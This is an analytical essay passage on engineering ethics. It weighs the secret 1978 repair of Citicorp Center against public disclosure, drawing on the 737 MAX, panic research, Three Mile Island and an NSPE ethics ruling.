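Workers finished the Citicorp repair before a dangerous storm came. Forty years later, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, also left people exposed to danger during a repair, but a second disaster happened before it was finished.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that all 189 people on board died. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that pushed the airplane's nose down when the nose seemed too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the missing guidance among the contributing factors in its final report.

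In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years, if Boeing did not change the software. The agency let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on the change. Passengers did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing a year later. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), a statement by the Democratic leaders of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes the report's finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The report's chapter on the months after the Lion Air crash includes a section called "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

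The FAA told pilots part of the truth in an emergency directive on November 7, 2018. The directive described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and reminded crews how to cut power to the motor that moves the horizontal tail, but it did not mention MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure devoted a section of its report to this omission. Boeing named MCAS in a message to airlines three days after the directive, and many pilots were angry that they had not heard of it before. Boeing told the public that the MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown.

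The directive worked like a delayed warning, because a crew would see the fault only in flight and might have seconds to recognize it and act. Some pilots managed this, including the crew that flew the Lion Air airplane the day before it crashed, who had the same fault, cut the power and landed safely. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure drew attention to a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took about ten seconds to respond, with a "catastrophic" result.

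On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's investigators found that the crew had cut the power, as the directive instructed, but then could not move the tail by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days.

#### Would the rule have grounded it?

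The FAA expected to require the new software by April 2019, about five and a half months after the Lion Air crash. Its forecast covered a fleet that would grow to thousands of airplanes, but fewer than 400 were in service at the time. If the risk was proportional to the number of airplanes, the forecast implies only a 1 to 2 percent chance of another crash before April.

The airplane's record suggested a much higher risk. The MAX had carried passengers for 17 months when the Lion Air flight crashed. A rate of one crash every 17 months implies a 28 percent chance of another within the next five and a half months. A single crash is weak evidence for any rate, but it was a reason to distrust a forecast that put the chance of a second so low.

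Suppose grounding 370 airplanes until April would have cost $300,000 per airplane each month, or $610 million in total. Suppose also that a crash would have killed about 170 people, that grounding would have saved all of them, and that preventing one death is worth $13 million in today's money.

| Basis for the interim risk | Chance of another crash | Expected lives saved by grounding | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
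| FAA forecast, scaled to the fleet | 1.5% | 2.6 | $33 million |
| The airplane's record | 28% | 48 | $620 million |

Waiting easily passes the test on the FAA's figures. On the airplane's record, the decision is about even before counting what a second crash would do to Boeing. The grounding that followed lasted 20 months in the United States and cost the company about $20 billion. A 28 percent chance of such a loss makes an early grounding much the better choice. A 1.5 percent chance adds only $300 million to the expected cost of waiting, which still leaves waiting ahead. The choice therefore depends on the interim risk, unlike at Citicorp.

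A second crash was nearly 20 times as likely under the higher estimate as under the lower one, so the crash that followed is good evidence that the lower estimate was wrong. It does not prove that the FAA should have known this in December.

Giving pilots fuller information passes the test on either estimate. Naming MCAS in the directive would have cost almost nothing. Simulator training would have cost more, but far less than grounding the fleet. Neither measure was certain to save the Ethiopian crew, who knew about the directive and still could not recover.

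The repair also took longer than planned. The FAA did not let the MAX carry passengers again until November 2020, after engineers had made changes beyond the original software fix. If the airplanes had kept flying until then, the interim risk would have lasted about two years instead of five and a half months. Based on the airplane's record, the chance of another crash in that time would have been about 77 percent.

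## Whether a warning would have caused panic

Kremer reports that LeMessurier defended his white lies by saying the truth would have frightened "people who don't need to be terrorized", though he admitted that those who knew the secret had been terrified. According to ENR's review of Greenburg's book, he also thought that hiding the repairs was justified at the time to avoid a panic.

Later writers mostly assumed that a warning would have caused panic. Karagianis writes that the whole problem was solved "without panic", and PBS contrasts the quiet repair with the "lawsuits and public panic" that might have occurred. The Online Ethics Center lists a chapter called "Accomplishing the Repair Without Causing Panic". None of them gives evidence that people would have panicked.

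In 1978 DeFord said only that the bank did not want people "concerned", but he could hardly have told a reporter that he feared a panic.

### Four harms under one name

A warning might have caused several kinds of harm that people loosely call panic. These harms differed in how likely they were and whom they would have hurt.

- Panic flight: frightened people scramble to escape with no thought for anyone else, as in a crush on an office stairway. Nusbaum feared something like this when he refused to let welders fill the building with smoke by day.
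- Over-evacuation: more people leave than need to, but in an orderly way.
- Distress: people are afraid, whether or not they leave. This is what LeMessurier meant by terror.
- Loss to the bank and the engineer: tenants leave, lawyers sue and reputations suffer.

LeMessurier seems to have dreaded an evacuation even if it went smoothly. He told Morgenstern that at the first meeting with the insurer's lawyers, Robertson predicted that the whole building would be empty within hours of Citicorp's hearing the news. "I almost fainted," he said. (Robertson did not remember making the prediction.)

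The most likely result of a warning was losses for LeMessurier and the bank. Morgenstern writes that LeMessurier faced possible litigation, probable bankruptcy and professional disgrace, and that Citicorp faced a "public-relations debacle" unless it found a plausible explanation for the work. Greenburg told Holland that LeMessurier believed disclosure would ruin his career.

These losses mattered, but the people who chose secrecy would have borne them, so they had a reason to overestimate the danger of panic, perhaps without noticing. They also kept the secret for more than sixteen years after the welders finished, when there was no longer anything to panic about, so fear of panic cannot have been their only motive.

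### What disaster researchers found

Sociologists began studying panic systematically after the Second World War. In the early 1950s, Enrico Quarantelli worked on a University of Chicago project that interviewed disaster survivors. In a 1954 article, he defined panic as acute fear in which people lose control of themselves and flee without regard for others or for better ways of escaping. He concluded that people panic only when they think they are about to be trapped, feel powerless to stop what is coming and feel that nobody will help them, so great danger or a crowd is not enough by itself.

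Later researchers mostly agreed that panic is unusual. Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, calls it "quite rare", at least in the United States. Schneier's *Elite Panic* quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit, who says that Quarantelli and other leading sociologists of disaster came away from their research with "enormous confidence in human nature". In another article, Clarke blames disaster films for the popular picture of people climbing over friends and family to save themselves, and says officials spread it too.

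The World Trade Center attacks of 2001 gave people much more reason to panic than any press release would have. NIST's investigators interviewed more than 1,000 survivors and estimated that about 99 percent of the people below the impact floors got out. Mass panic on the stairs would have made that very unlikely.

Panic appears rare in this research partly because Quarantelli defined it narrowly. Researchers also depend heavily on survivors, who may describe their own conduct favorably, and cannot interview those who died. A 2019 review led by Milad Haghani found that specialists in crowd movement use "panic" in so many ways that the word is of little use, and recommended studying specific behaviors instead. Most of the evidence also comes from fires, storms and attacks that had already begun, so it is weaker evidence of how office workers would react to news that their building might collapse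 next month.

An announcement in early August would have met none of Quarantelli's conditions for panic, because the air was still, the elevators were running and anyone who was worried could go home. An evacuation order on September 1 would have come closer to meeting them, because people would have had perhaps only hours to escape a danger they had just heard of. By waiting until a storm approached, the planners would have given the warning when panic was most likely.

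The people who knew about the flaw were badly frightened but kept working, which is a little evidence that a warning would not have caused panic. LeMessurier's New York office was on Madison Avenue, two avenues west of the tower, and the repair team held its first meeting on the thirtieth floor, beside the weakest joint. DeFord was so anxious that Mike Reilly of the Red Cross wondered whether he was "going to make it". They were hardly typical, since they had a job to do and received forecasts four times a day, but tenants with the same forecasts might have been nearly as calm.

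Officials often expect the public to behave worse than this. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) describe how people in charge may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. They draw on many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks, and call their argument "evocative, not definitive". The people in charge at Citicorp feared panic, and they would have caused it if a sudden order had set off the stampede that the secrecy was supposed to prevent. The engineers and executives were scared, but they did not panic and mostly made sensible decisions about the repair.

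Fear of panic flight was therefore a poor reason for silence in August. NSPE's ethics board considered the wish to avoid panic legitimate but not enough to justify silence. If "panic" means a stampede, even that may give the concern too much weight. The risk of over-evacuation, in which people outside the danger area also leave, is a separate concern.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, seven months after Hurricane Ella, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Two days later Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. Far more people left than he had advised to leave.

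Sources disagree on how many people near Three Mile Island were advised to leave. NIRS, an antinuclear campaign group, estimates about 3,400, while *Chronology of Emergency Preparedness Problems at Three Mile Island*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, puts the number at 5,000. About 144,000 people left, according to *Could a Three Mile Island related mass evacuation happen today* (2019), a report by the regional public broadcaster WITF.

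NIRS also says that up to 200,000 people left, and equates this with 39 percent of the population within 15 miles. But about 370,000 people lived within 15 miles, and 39 percent of that is about 144,000. The 200,000 figure may include people from farther away.

The official figure comes from a telephone survey of about 1,500 households that Cynthia Flynn carried out for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a few months after the accident. Her estimates by distance are more informative than the total.

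| Distance from the plant | People who left | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 miles | 21,000 | 60% |
| 5 to 10 miles | 56,000 | 44% |
| 10 to 15 miles | 67,000 | 32% |

On these numbers, between 29 and 42 people left for each person the governor had advised to go. This ratio exaggerates the overreaction, because preschool children cannot leave alone. But if each of the 3,400 had taken three relatives along, 13,600 people would have left on the governor's advice, which is still less than a tenth of the number who did.

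The share of residents who left fell steadily with distance from Three Mile Island, as it would if people were weighing the danger rather than panicking, and most residents within 15 miles stayed. Many of those who left were surely frightened, and WITF describes highways choked with people "desperately" trying to get out. In Flynn's survey, more than four in five evacuees gave confusing information as one reason for leaving, and about three quarters wanted to avoid the confusion or danger of a forced evacuation later. That was a reasonable concern, because officials were considering whether to move nearly a third of a million people.

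Three Mile Island provides support for the fear of over-evacuation but almost none for the fear of a stampede. It also shows how a vague warning can make over-evacuation worse. Parents who learned that the air might be dangerous for a four-year-old had to guess whether it was safe for a seven-year-old.

#### The same reaction in Midtown

The earlier estimate assumed that a public announcement at Citicorp would cost the bank $10 million and save 15 expected lives, worth $45 million. It left out the cost of people staying away without being asked. If 39 percent of the 200,000 people in the evacuation zone had missed five days of work, at $100 a day each, that would have added $39 million and brought the total cost to $49 million, slightly more than the announcement was worth.

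The announcement breaks even if 35 percent of the people in the zone stay away for a week. If the damper could be relied on, the benefit falls to $13.5 million, and the announcement is no longer worth its cost once 3.5 percent stay away. Over-evacuation could therefore have made even a mild warning cost more than it was worth.

I doubt the reaction in New York would have been as large as the one near Harrisburg. People there feared radiation, which they could not see and whose reach they could not judge. The danger from the tower extended about three and a half blocks, unless other buildings fell too, and it depended on the weather. A clear announcement could have included both facts. I would expect many of the tower's tenants to have stayed away for a few days, along with far fewer people half a mile away, but nobody tested this.

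The distress a warning would have caused is harder to estimate. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that the accident's main effect on health was mental stress, most of it short-lived. At Citicorp, nearly all the fear would have come from the warning itself, since people could see nothing wrong with the building. LeMessurier spoke of people who did not need to be terrorized. That describes those in the outer part of the zone fairly well, because someone ten blocks away could have done little with the news except worry, but the tower's own workers could have stayed home when the wind rose.

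### The crane on West 57th Street

New York publicly evacuated part of Midtown during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. On the afternoon of October 29, as the storm approached, the wind bent back the boom of a crane on One57, an unfinished apartment tower on West 57th Street, roughly half a mile from Citicorp Center. The boom hung about 1,000 feet above the street. The city announced the danger, closed the surrounding streets and evacuated nearby buildings, including a large hotel. The boom held, and nobody in the street was hurt. Workers tied it to the building several days later, and the closures lasted nearly a week.

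This is encouraging but limited evidence about frank warnings. The storm had already closed offices and stopped the subway, so the streets were unusually empty. Anyone with a television could see the broken crane, and the police had to clear a few blocks instead of 156. Officials also had no earlier assurance to retract.

The larger warning that week went less well. The day before the crane failed, the city had ordered about 375,000 people to leave low-lying areas. Many stayed home, and the storm killed 43 people in the city. People who doubt a warning or find it inconvenient may be a bigger problem than the panic LeMessurier feared.

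### Reporters, lawyers and tired listeners

A defender of silence can argue that publicity would have slowed the welders, even if it caused no panic. Morgenstern's account offers some support for this. Reporters swamped Robertson's switchboard with calls just because they had noticed a meeting, and the bank's managers kept their lawyers "on the sidelines" until September 13. LeMessurier would have found it hard to direct the order of the repairs while giving interviews or preparing for a lawsuit.

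The welders were less exposed to disruption, since a crowd on Lexington Avenue could not have reached them, and the bank could have hired more people to answer calls. Lawsuits were a more serious threat, because engineers who expect to be sued may stop speaking frankly to one another. But nobody has shown that publicity would have delayed the repair. If it had led a judge to close the tower, the work might have finished sooner.

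Nusbaum raised a better objection, which concerns the effect on the next engineer. He praised the city officials for not attacking LeMessurier and asked, "why should anybody ever talk?" An engineer who expects public disgrace may keep a dangerous mistake to himself, and then there is neither a warning nor a repair. The worry is realistic, since LeMessurier considered staying silent. His reputation survived the story in 1995, but that does not settle the question, because by then the tower was safe and he could tell the story himself. Reporters would probably have been much rougher in August 1978, when the outcome was unknown.

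People warned for weeks might also have stopped listening. Studies of false alarms have reached different conclusions. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by between 12 and 29 percent. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who questioned coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996, found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people left for the next storm.

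Even at the higher tornado figure, a warning would have lost only part of its benefit. The tower's tenants would also have had little time to grow tired of alarms, since the weather watch lasted six weeks and produced one serious scare. Alarm fatigue would have been a much stronger argument for silence if the repair had taken years.

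## Whether secrecy was justified without the consent of those at risk

Fear of panic is only one part of the case for secrecy. The full argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Crews were removing the danger quickly.
2. A public warning would have done more harm than good.
3. Competent authorities knew about the danger and agreed to the plan.
4. Therefore nobody needed to tell the people at risk.

Of the defenders, Vardaro comes closest to making this argument when he writes that LeMessurier's team, by not telling the public, stopped "mass hysteria from causing its own safety threat". LeMessurier gave another reason for waiting in a speech twenty years later: "You don't just cause havoc without having a solution." That justifies a few days' silence while he worked out the repair, but by August 3 he had a plan and a contractor who thought it would work.

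The first premise is mostly true, although the repair ran through hurricane season. The second is true of evacuating the whole neighborhood but doubtful for a simple announcement about the tower. Even if a warning would have done slightly more harm than good, the argument would still depend on how much weight the authorities' agreement deserves and whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

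### The ethics board's ruling

In 1998 the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) ruled on a hypothetical case that closely resembled Citicorp. According to Kremer, a 1996 cover story about the tower in the magazine Civil Engineering helped prompt it. A Stanley H. Goldstein, apparently the partner who had run LeMessurier's New York office, co-wrote the story.

In Case 98-9, Engineer A has designed a large commercial building with innovative features. After tenants move in, he discovers that he left something out of his calculations and that the building could collapse in severe but not unusual winds, perhaps with a domino effect on the surrounding area. He tells the architect and the client. Together with Engineer B, the city engineer, they agree on repairs that will take a few months, with storm monitoring and an evacuation plan in the meantime. The client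 and the architect want the repairs done in the evenings and the whole matter kept secret. Engineer B worries about the office workers' right to know, but the client and the architect reply that the danger of panic outweighs that right.

The board asked whether Engineer A acted ethically in complying with the wish for secrecy, and whether Engineer B acted ethically in maintaining it. It weighed these sections of the society's code:

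| Section | Duty |
|---|---|
| I.1 | Hold the public's safety, health and welfare "paramount" |
| II.1.a | When overruled in a way that endangers life or property, notify the client and any other appropriate authority |
| II.1.c | Reveal nothing without the client's consent, except as the law or the code authorizes or requires |
| II.4 | Act as the client's faithful agent or trustee |
| III.4 | Keep the client's confidential business information private |

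The board answered no to both questions. It called Engineer A's prompt report to the client "ethical and commendable", but said that withholding critical information from thousands of people in danger for a significant period was "not a valid alternative". It settled the conflict between client and public with the word "paramount" and the exception in II.1.c, which releases an engineer from confidentiality when the code requires him to speak. The board therefore rejected the view, which Vardaro raises, that loyalty to the client might come first.

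The precedents cited in Case 98-9 fit it less well than the ruling implies. In NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety Violations*, Case 89-7, a client told an engineer about electrical and mechanical faults in an apartment building he was selling "as is". The engineer realized that the faults could injure the occupants but did not report them to any authority. In another case, a client refused to pay for a full-time representative on a dangerous construction site, and the engineer kept working on the project anyway. Both clients refused to deal with the danger, so the engineer's silence helped to leave it in place, whereas the client in Case 98-9 agreed to the repair.

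Section II.1.a also applies only when somebody overrules an engineer's judgment. Nobody overruled Engineer A about the repair, and the section fits LeMessurier even less well because he wanted the secrecy himself. The ruling therefore rests mainly on I.1, the paramount duty to the public, which makes no exception for a danger that somebody is already fixing. A collapse during the repair would kill as many people as one before the work began.

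The board condemned the two engineers in Case 98-9 for silence alone. Nobody in that hypothetical lies, so the board had no reason to consider the code's separate canon on truthful public statements, which Kremer cites against the participants at Citicorp. By the board's standard, the conduct at Citicorp was worse than in the hypothetical because it involved lying as well as silence.

The society used the same facts for an ethics contest in 1999, and the winning entry reached essentially the same conclusion. NSPE's *Citicorp Center Lessons* (2026) repeats the ruling and adds that an engineer's obligations go beyond the technical repair when people are using a dangerous building.

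### Why telling the city was not enough

The board accepted that Engineer B might count as an "appropriate authority". But it said the danger was so great that both engineers should have pressed hard to protect the public and to have higher authorities notified.

The board's reasoning is short, but another precedent helps explain it. In Case 88-6, a city engineer found that a sewage plant could not handle the waste from several food-processing plants. Her superior ordered her to discuss the problem only with him. She told other city officials anyway and lost responsibility for the system, and the board still held that she had to go further. An engineer notifies an authority so that somebody will protect the public, and she has not yet achieved that if the authority helps keep the secret.

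The board also said Engineer A should have told his client that he owed the client confidentiality but had an overriding duty to see that the public was protected. He should have explained that he would have to inform the appropriate authorities unless the client and architect immediately made and carried out a plan to do so. The board thought that, with help from lawyers and a public relations firm, such a plan could have avoided panic and sensational coverage.

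This approach would have given the client the first chance to speak and some control over the wording, but no veto. LeMessurier was in a strong position to try it. "I just didn't give them a choice," he told Karagianis about the repair. He could have insisted just as firmly on an honest announcement while Wriston was still drafting the press release, but instead he gave the bank material for its cover story.

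LeMessurier told more people in authority than Engineer A did. The ten officials he briefed, along with the police and the mayor's emergency staff, can reasonably be counted as the higher authorities. The third premise is therefore narrowly true, but the officials had little chance to decide independently. The bank had already made its announcement, and their account of the flaw came from the engineer whose firm had made the mistake. Morgenstern thinks they could reasonably do little more than praise LeMessurier and ask for progress reports, but they could at least have declined to repeat the bank's story.

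### Could officials consent for the public?

People routinely let officials accept risks on their behalf. An inspector, for example, checks an elevator's cable against a published standard without asking each passenger to approve it, and passengers who dislike the standard can complain, sue or vote for different officials.

The tower had no such standard during its weeks of repair. The engineer who designed it, the bank that owned it and the bank's adviser decided, in effect, that people could go on working there. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent criticizes a similar arrangement in physics, where scientists chosen by the people running an experiment use their personal criteria to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Even sincere experts may not share the public's view of risk. Kent adds that reassurance without an agreed threshold can look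 like public relations, and Citibank's reassurance was public relations.

Officials could have supplied some of the missing independence, but only if the public could hold them to account. A police chief who keeps a kidnapping quiet can explain the decision afterward, and people can judge it. New York's officials gave no such explanation when the welders finished. Kremer accuses Parascandola, the acting commissioner, of using a position of public trust "to further the deception". A clerk who read Parascandola's reassurance in the Daily News on August 9 and then went to work in the tower had in some sense chosen to be there, but she relied on false information from the official responsible for her safety.

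The city's agreement counted as permission for the repair, which was the building department's responsibility. That agreement is much harder to treat as the tenants' consent to stay in the tower, because the officials who gave it were helping to mislead the tenants.

### What the premises leave out

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require assuming that people have a claim to know about a danger only when telling them reduces total harm. Kremer rejects this assumption, writing that "paternalistic behavior" by LeMessurier, the bank, the city and the rest denied other people their autonomy, meaning their authority to run their own lives.

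A smaller case illustrates his objection. Suppose a landlord finds a gas leak that will take six weeks to repair. The fire department knows, and the landlord has calculated that telling the forty tenants would cause slightly more distress than it would prevent. A tenant with a new baby would still feel wronged when she found out, because she could have stayed with her sister, an option the landlord's calculation left out. People know things about their own lives that planners do not. Someone who worked in the tower and had unused vacation or a spare desk in another building could have avoided the danger with almost no inconvenience.

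Calling the secrecy paternalism may be too generous, because a paternalist acts for the good of the people he overrides, and the bank and LeMessurier were also protecting themselves.

LeMessurier's later remarks suggest that he gave little weight to what occupants might want to know. Kremer reports that LeMessurier, in a 1996 talk at MIT, mentioned an important fifty-story building that was "totally under-designed" and likely to collapse, and refused to name it. Vardaro suggests he may have been making the point that he had freely chosen to confess about Citicorp. But the argument for secrecy at Citicorp would apply to this other building only if somebody was repairing it, and neither Kremer nor Vardaro reports him saying that anyone was.

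#### How large a risk needs consent?

Kremer's objection cannot mean that every risk requires permission. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, and nobody could ask them all. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* asks how exposing people to a merely possible harm can infringe their rights. Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines the objection that a right against risk would forbid all ordinary activities. One reply is that the right applies only above some threshold. Another is that people may infringe the right but then owe compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the objection looks fatal unless somebody can say where the threshold lies.

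Defenders of secrecy cannot rely on the compensation reply, because tenants could not claim compensation for a risk they had never heard of. The threshold reply depends on how large the risk was. On LeMessurier's figures, the chance of a collapse during the repair was about 0.3 percent with the damper working. An office worker who spent 40 of the 168 hours in a week in the tower therefore had about one chance in 1,400 of being inside during a collapse. If the secret evacuation plan would have saved 60 percent of these workers, the risk drops to one in 3,500. For comparison, about 50,000 Americans died on the roads in 1978, or one person in 38,000 over six weeks.

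The secret risk was about eleven times the risk from traffic, even with a working damper and a fairly successful evacuation. Losing the damper would have more than tripled it. There is no agreed threshold, but it would be odd to set one higher than this.

#### Would they have agreed?

A defender of the secrecy might say that the tenants would have accepted it if anyone could have asked them. Enoch argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that what people would have agreed to can sometimes make a moral difference. He separates two concerns about autonomy, nonalienation (living in line with one's own values) and sovereignty (having the final say). A doctor who treats an unconscious patient as the patient would have wished respects her values, although she has no say at the time.

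Unlike the unconscious patient, the tenants could decide for themselves, and their hypothetical agreement could not replace that decision. At most, it could show that the secrecy suited their values, and it probably suited some tenants and not others.

Nobody can ask a tenant to approve a secret about her building without revealing it, but people can agree to a rule in advance. A lease could allow the owner to keep quiet about a structural fault for, say, ten days while arranging repairs, provided the owner then tells tenants everything. No account of Citicorp mentions such an agreement.

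The flaw's technical complexity did not justify secrecy either. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on consent and social robots, explains that technical or risky settings usually call for a higher standard of consent, with experts sharing accessible information in good faith. Similarly, *Ethical Considerations on Nanotechnology* (2022) says that employees can exercise their autonomy only if the assessment of workplace hazards is transparent, comprehensible and credible. A secretary could decide whether to stay home in a gale without understanding chevron braces, but she had to be able to stay home without losing her job. Real consent would therefore have required the bank and its tenants to excuse absences.

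#### Who had the best claim to be told?

Contractualists hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. They disagree about whether to judge this beforehand, when everyone faces only a chance of harm, or afterwards, from the position of those actually harmed. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, argues that the second view remains viable, although it seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities.

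Someone who worked in the tower has a good complaint about the secrecy, whether we judge it by the risk she faced or by what a collapse would have done to her. The news would have caused her some worry and perhaps kept her at home for a few days, but it would have given her a chance to avoid an unusually large risk. If the tower had fallen and killed her, it would have been very hard to persuade her family that she had been better off not knowing. The congregation of St. Peter's could make much the same complaint.

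A resident ten blocks away has a weaker complaint, because he could have done little with the news except worry.

In practice the bank could not have told the tenants without the whole city finding out. It would have had to tell the public clearly who was in danger and who was not.

### Praise for the confession

LeMessurier's admirers mostly praise something other than his secrecy. Robertson told Morgenstern that he admired LeMessurier for being "very forthcoming", and doubted that all engineers would do the same. This is strong testimony from a rival who had spent the summer looking for faults in LeMessurier's design. But LeMessurier was forthcoming with the architect, the bank and the city, and Robertson's praise does not cover keeping the flaw from the tenants.

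Caroline Whitbeck presented William LeMessurier on the Online Ethics Center website as an example of responsible conduct. According to Kremer, the site placed him beside Rachel Carson, who wrote about the dangers of pesticides, and Roger Boisjoly, the engineer known for his role in the Challenger disaster. Whitbeck describes the case as "at least" a story of someone evaluating an overlooked hazard and organizing people to remove it. That description is fair, but it would be equally true if the bank had told everyone. The comparison with Carson is less apt because she took her warning to the public.

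Shortly after LeMessurier's death, Hoke (2007), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, called his conduct exemplary under the society's code. She quotes a guideline against dishonest practices but never mentions that he and the bank misled the public, so her verdict covers the repair but not the secrecy.

Morgenstern goes further, writing that the crisis produced "heroes, but no villains" and that everyone connected with the repairs behaved in exemplary fashion. Since he had just described the cover story and the commissioner's false reassurance, this amounts to approval of the secrecy, or at least forgiveness. He offers no argument for it beyond the happy outcome. LeMessurier also appealed to the outcome when he told students that the most wonderful part of his story was that "nothing bad happened". But the odds had favored that outcome all along, and it does little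 to settle whether the tenants should have known.

*The Ethical Engineer* (McGinn, 2018) includes the tower among its eighteen case studies, and its general principles help separate the confession from what followed. Danne's (2019) review of the book summarizes them as four basic responsibilities of engineers: not to cause harm or an unreasonable risk of it, to try to prevent harm, to try to alert and inform people about the risk of harm, and to serve the legitimate interests of their employer or client.

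LeMessurier's firm failed on the first when it sized the bolts. LeMessurier did very well on the second. On the third, he informed everyone who could help with the repair but almost nobody who might be under the tower if it fell. The fourth supports the bank only if its wish for secrecy was a legitimate interest, and a false assurance of safety is hard to call legitimate.

LeMessurier's courage in confessing does not count in favor of the secrecy. Confessing was brave because it threatened his career and his firm, which the secrecy protected. ASCE's review of Greenburg's book notes both that he disclosed the flaw and that he was "complicit in keeping the danger publicly quiet".

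### The incentive to confess

Nusbaum asked why anybody would talk if people destroyed a man like LeMessurier for it. That concern is the best reason for treating LeMessurier gently, and it may also be the best reason for secrecy, because hiding a flaw is much more dangerous than repairing it quietly.

In the earlier starting case, a public warning would have saved 15 expected lives during the repair. If LeMessurier had said nothing and nobody else had found the flaw, the building would have had about a 48 percent chance of collapsing over ten years without the damper, an expected loss of roughly 2,400 lives with 5,000 people in danger. On these figures, a practice of public warnings would lose more lives than it saved if it frightened even one engineer in 150 into hiding a similar flaw.

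The fear is realistic. Danne reports that McGinn found few legal protections or financial rewards for engineers who speak up, and concluded that a clear conscience would motivate them more. LeMessurier was lucky by comparison. His insurer paid $2 million and he expected his premium to rise, but according to the Online Ethics Center, his secretary persuaded the insurers that he had "prevented one of the worst insurance disasters of all time", and they lowered it.

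But engineers are more likely to fear ruin than to fear tenants learning of a flaw, and the risk of ruin can be reduced without keeping tenants uninformed. Aviation had already tried this. Since 1976, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a program run by NASA have usually escaped penalties, and NASA publishes what it learns with the names removed. A warning about a skyscraper has to identify the building, so reporters would soon have found LeMessurier. Even so, the bank could have settled with him on the same generous terms, and the city could have praised his honesty in public instead of in Robertson's office.

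Secrecy also kept LeMessurier's example from encouraging other engineers to admit their mistakes. An engineer who found a similar mistake in 1980 could not take courage from his lowered insurance premium or the officials' kind words, because only a small circle knew he had confessed.

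## What was lost by staying silent after the repair

By the end of October 1978, the welders had finished and Citicorp Center could withstand a 700-year storm. A public account could no longer cause a panic or delay the work, but the people who knew about the flaw kept it secret for another sixteen and a half years.

Some motives for silence outlasted the repair. Nusbaum's worry that harsh treatment would stop engineers from confessing applied as much in November as in August. LeMessurier still had a career to protect, and Citicorp had a building to sell. According to Morgenstern, it sold the tower's office space to Japanese buyers in about 1987 at "a handsome profit". He does not report whether the buyers knew about the repair.

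### What stayed hidden

LeMessurier's Project SERENE file stayed confidential until Morgenstern drew on it in 1995. In 2019, Park and colleagues wrote that apparently neither the file nor the wind tunnel laboratory's 1975 report had yet been made public. The bank's settlement with LeMessurier also helped keep the story quiet. Because nobody sued, no court took testimony or put the drawings and calculations on the public record.

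In the early 1990s LeMessurier began telling the story to his classes at Harvard and to Morgenstern. In early April 1995 he presented "Forty Years of Wind Engineering: A Personal Memoir" to a congress of structural engineers in Boston. He promised to describe "the learning process" through the design problems of real buildings, but Kremer found that the paper discusses Citicorp at length and never mentions the crisis.

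*The New Yorker* published the story less than two months later, and its fact-checkers had finished with the manuscript two years before that, so LeMessurier knew that the secret would probably come out soon. He may have been leaving the story to the magazine, but his fellow engineers, who had the most to learn from it, heard nothing from him at a meeting on this subject.

The omission is harder to excuse because in Project SERENE he had explained his firm's oversight partly by saying that diagonal winds on ordinary buildings were "generally not discussed in the literature or in the classroom". He could have started that discussion himself at any time after 1978 without confessing. A short paper would have warned other designers that a diagonal wind's two pushes add up in the braces of a tower without corner columns, even if it said nothing about bolts or a secret repair.

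### Other buildings and the building code

None of the main accounts describes anyone checking other towers for the same weakness after 1978. LeMessurier knew to check two planned Pittsburgh towers with similar braces because he was the consultant on them, but other firms had no reason to check theirs.

The harm done by the silence has to be inferred. If another tower had the flaw LeMessurier thought he had found, an annual risk of one in sixteen would have given it a 66 percent chance of facing at least one storm strong enough to topple it during the years of silence. At an annual risk of one in fifty-five, the chance would have been 26 percent. No skyscraper blew down in that time, so such towers were probably very rare, or sturdier than his method implied.

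According to Kremer, after mentioning the under-designed building he would not name, LeMessurier told his MIT audience that "there are a lot of them out there". Kremer's text dates the talk to 1996, but his note cites the recording that the Online Ethics Center dates to November 17, 1995. By then *The New Yorker* had made LeMessurier famous for speaking up. He may have been exaggerating for effect, but if he was not, he was still keeping structural weaknesses secret from the public, as he had with Citicorp.

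The building code is a similar case. Duthinh, writing for Engineers Ireland, finds it curious that LeMessurier did not try to change New York's code, which by LeMessurier's own account was dangerously inadequate because it left out diagonal winds. His inaction is well documented, but it may have done little damage. Most towers have columns at their corners and handle diagonal winds easily, and if the NIST study is right, the old rule was adequate even for a tower like Citicorp. Still, the city lost the chance to debate the rule's adequacy in 1979 instead of forty years later.

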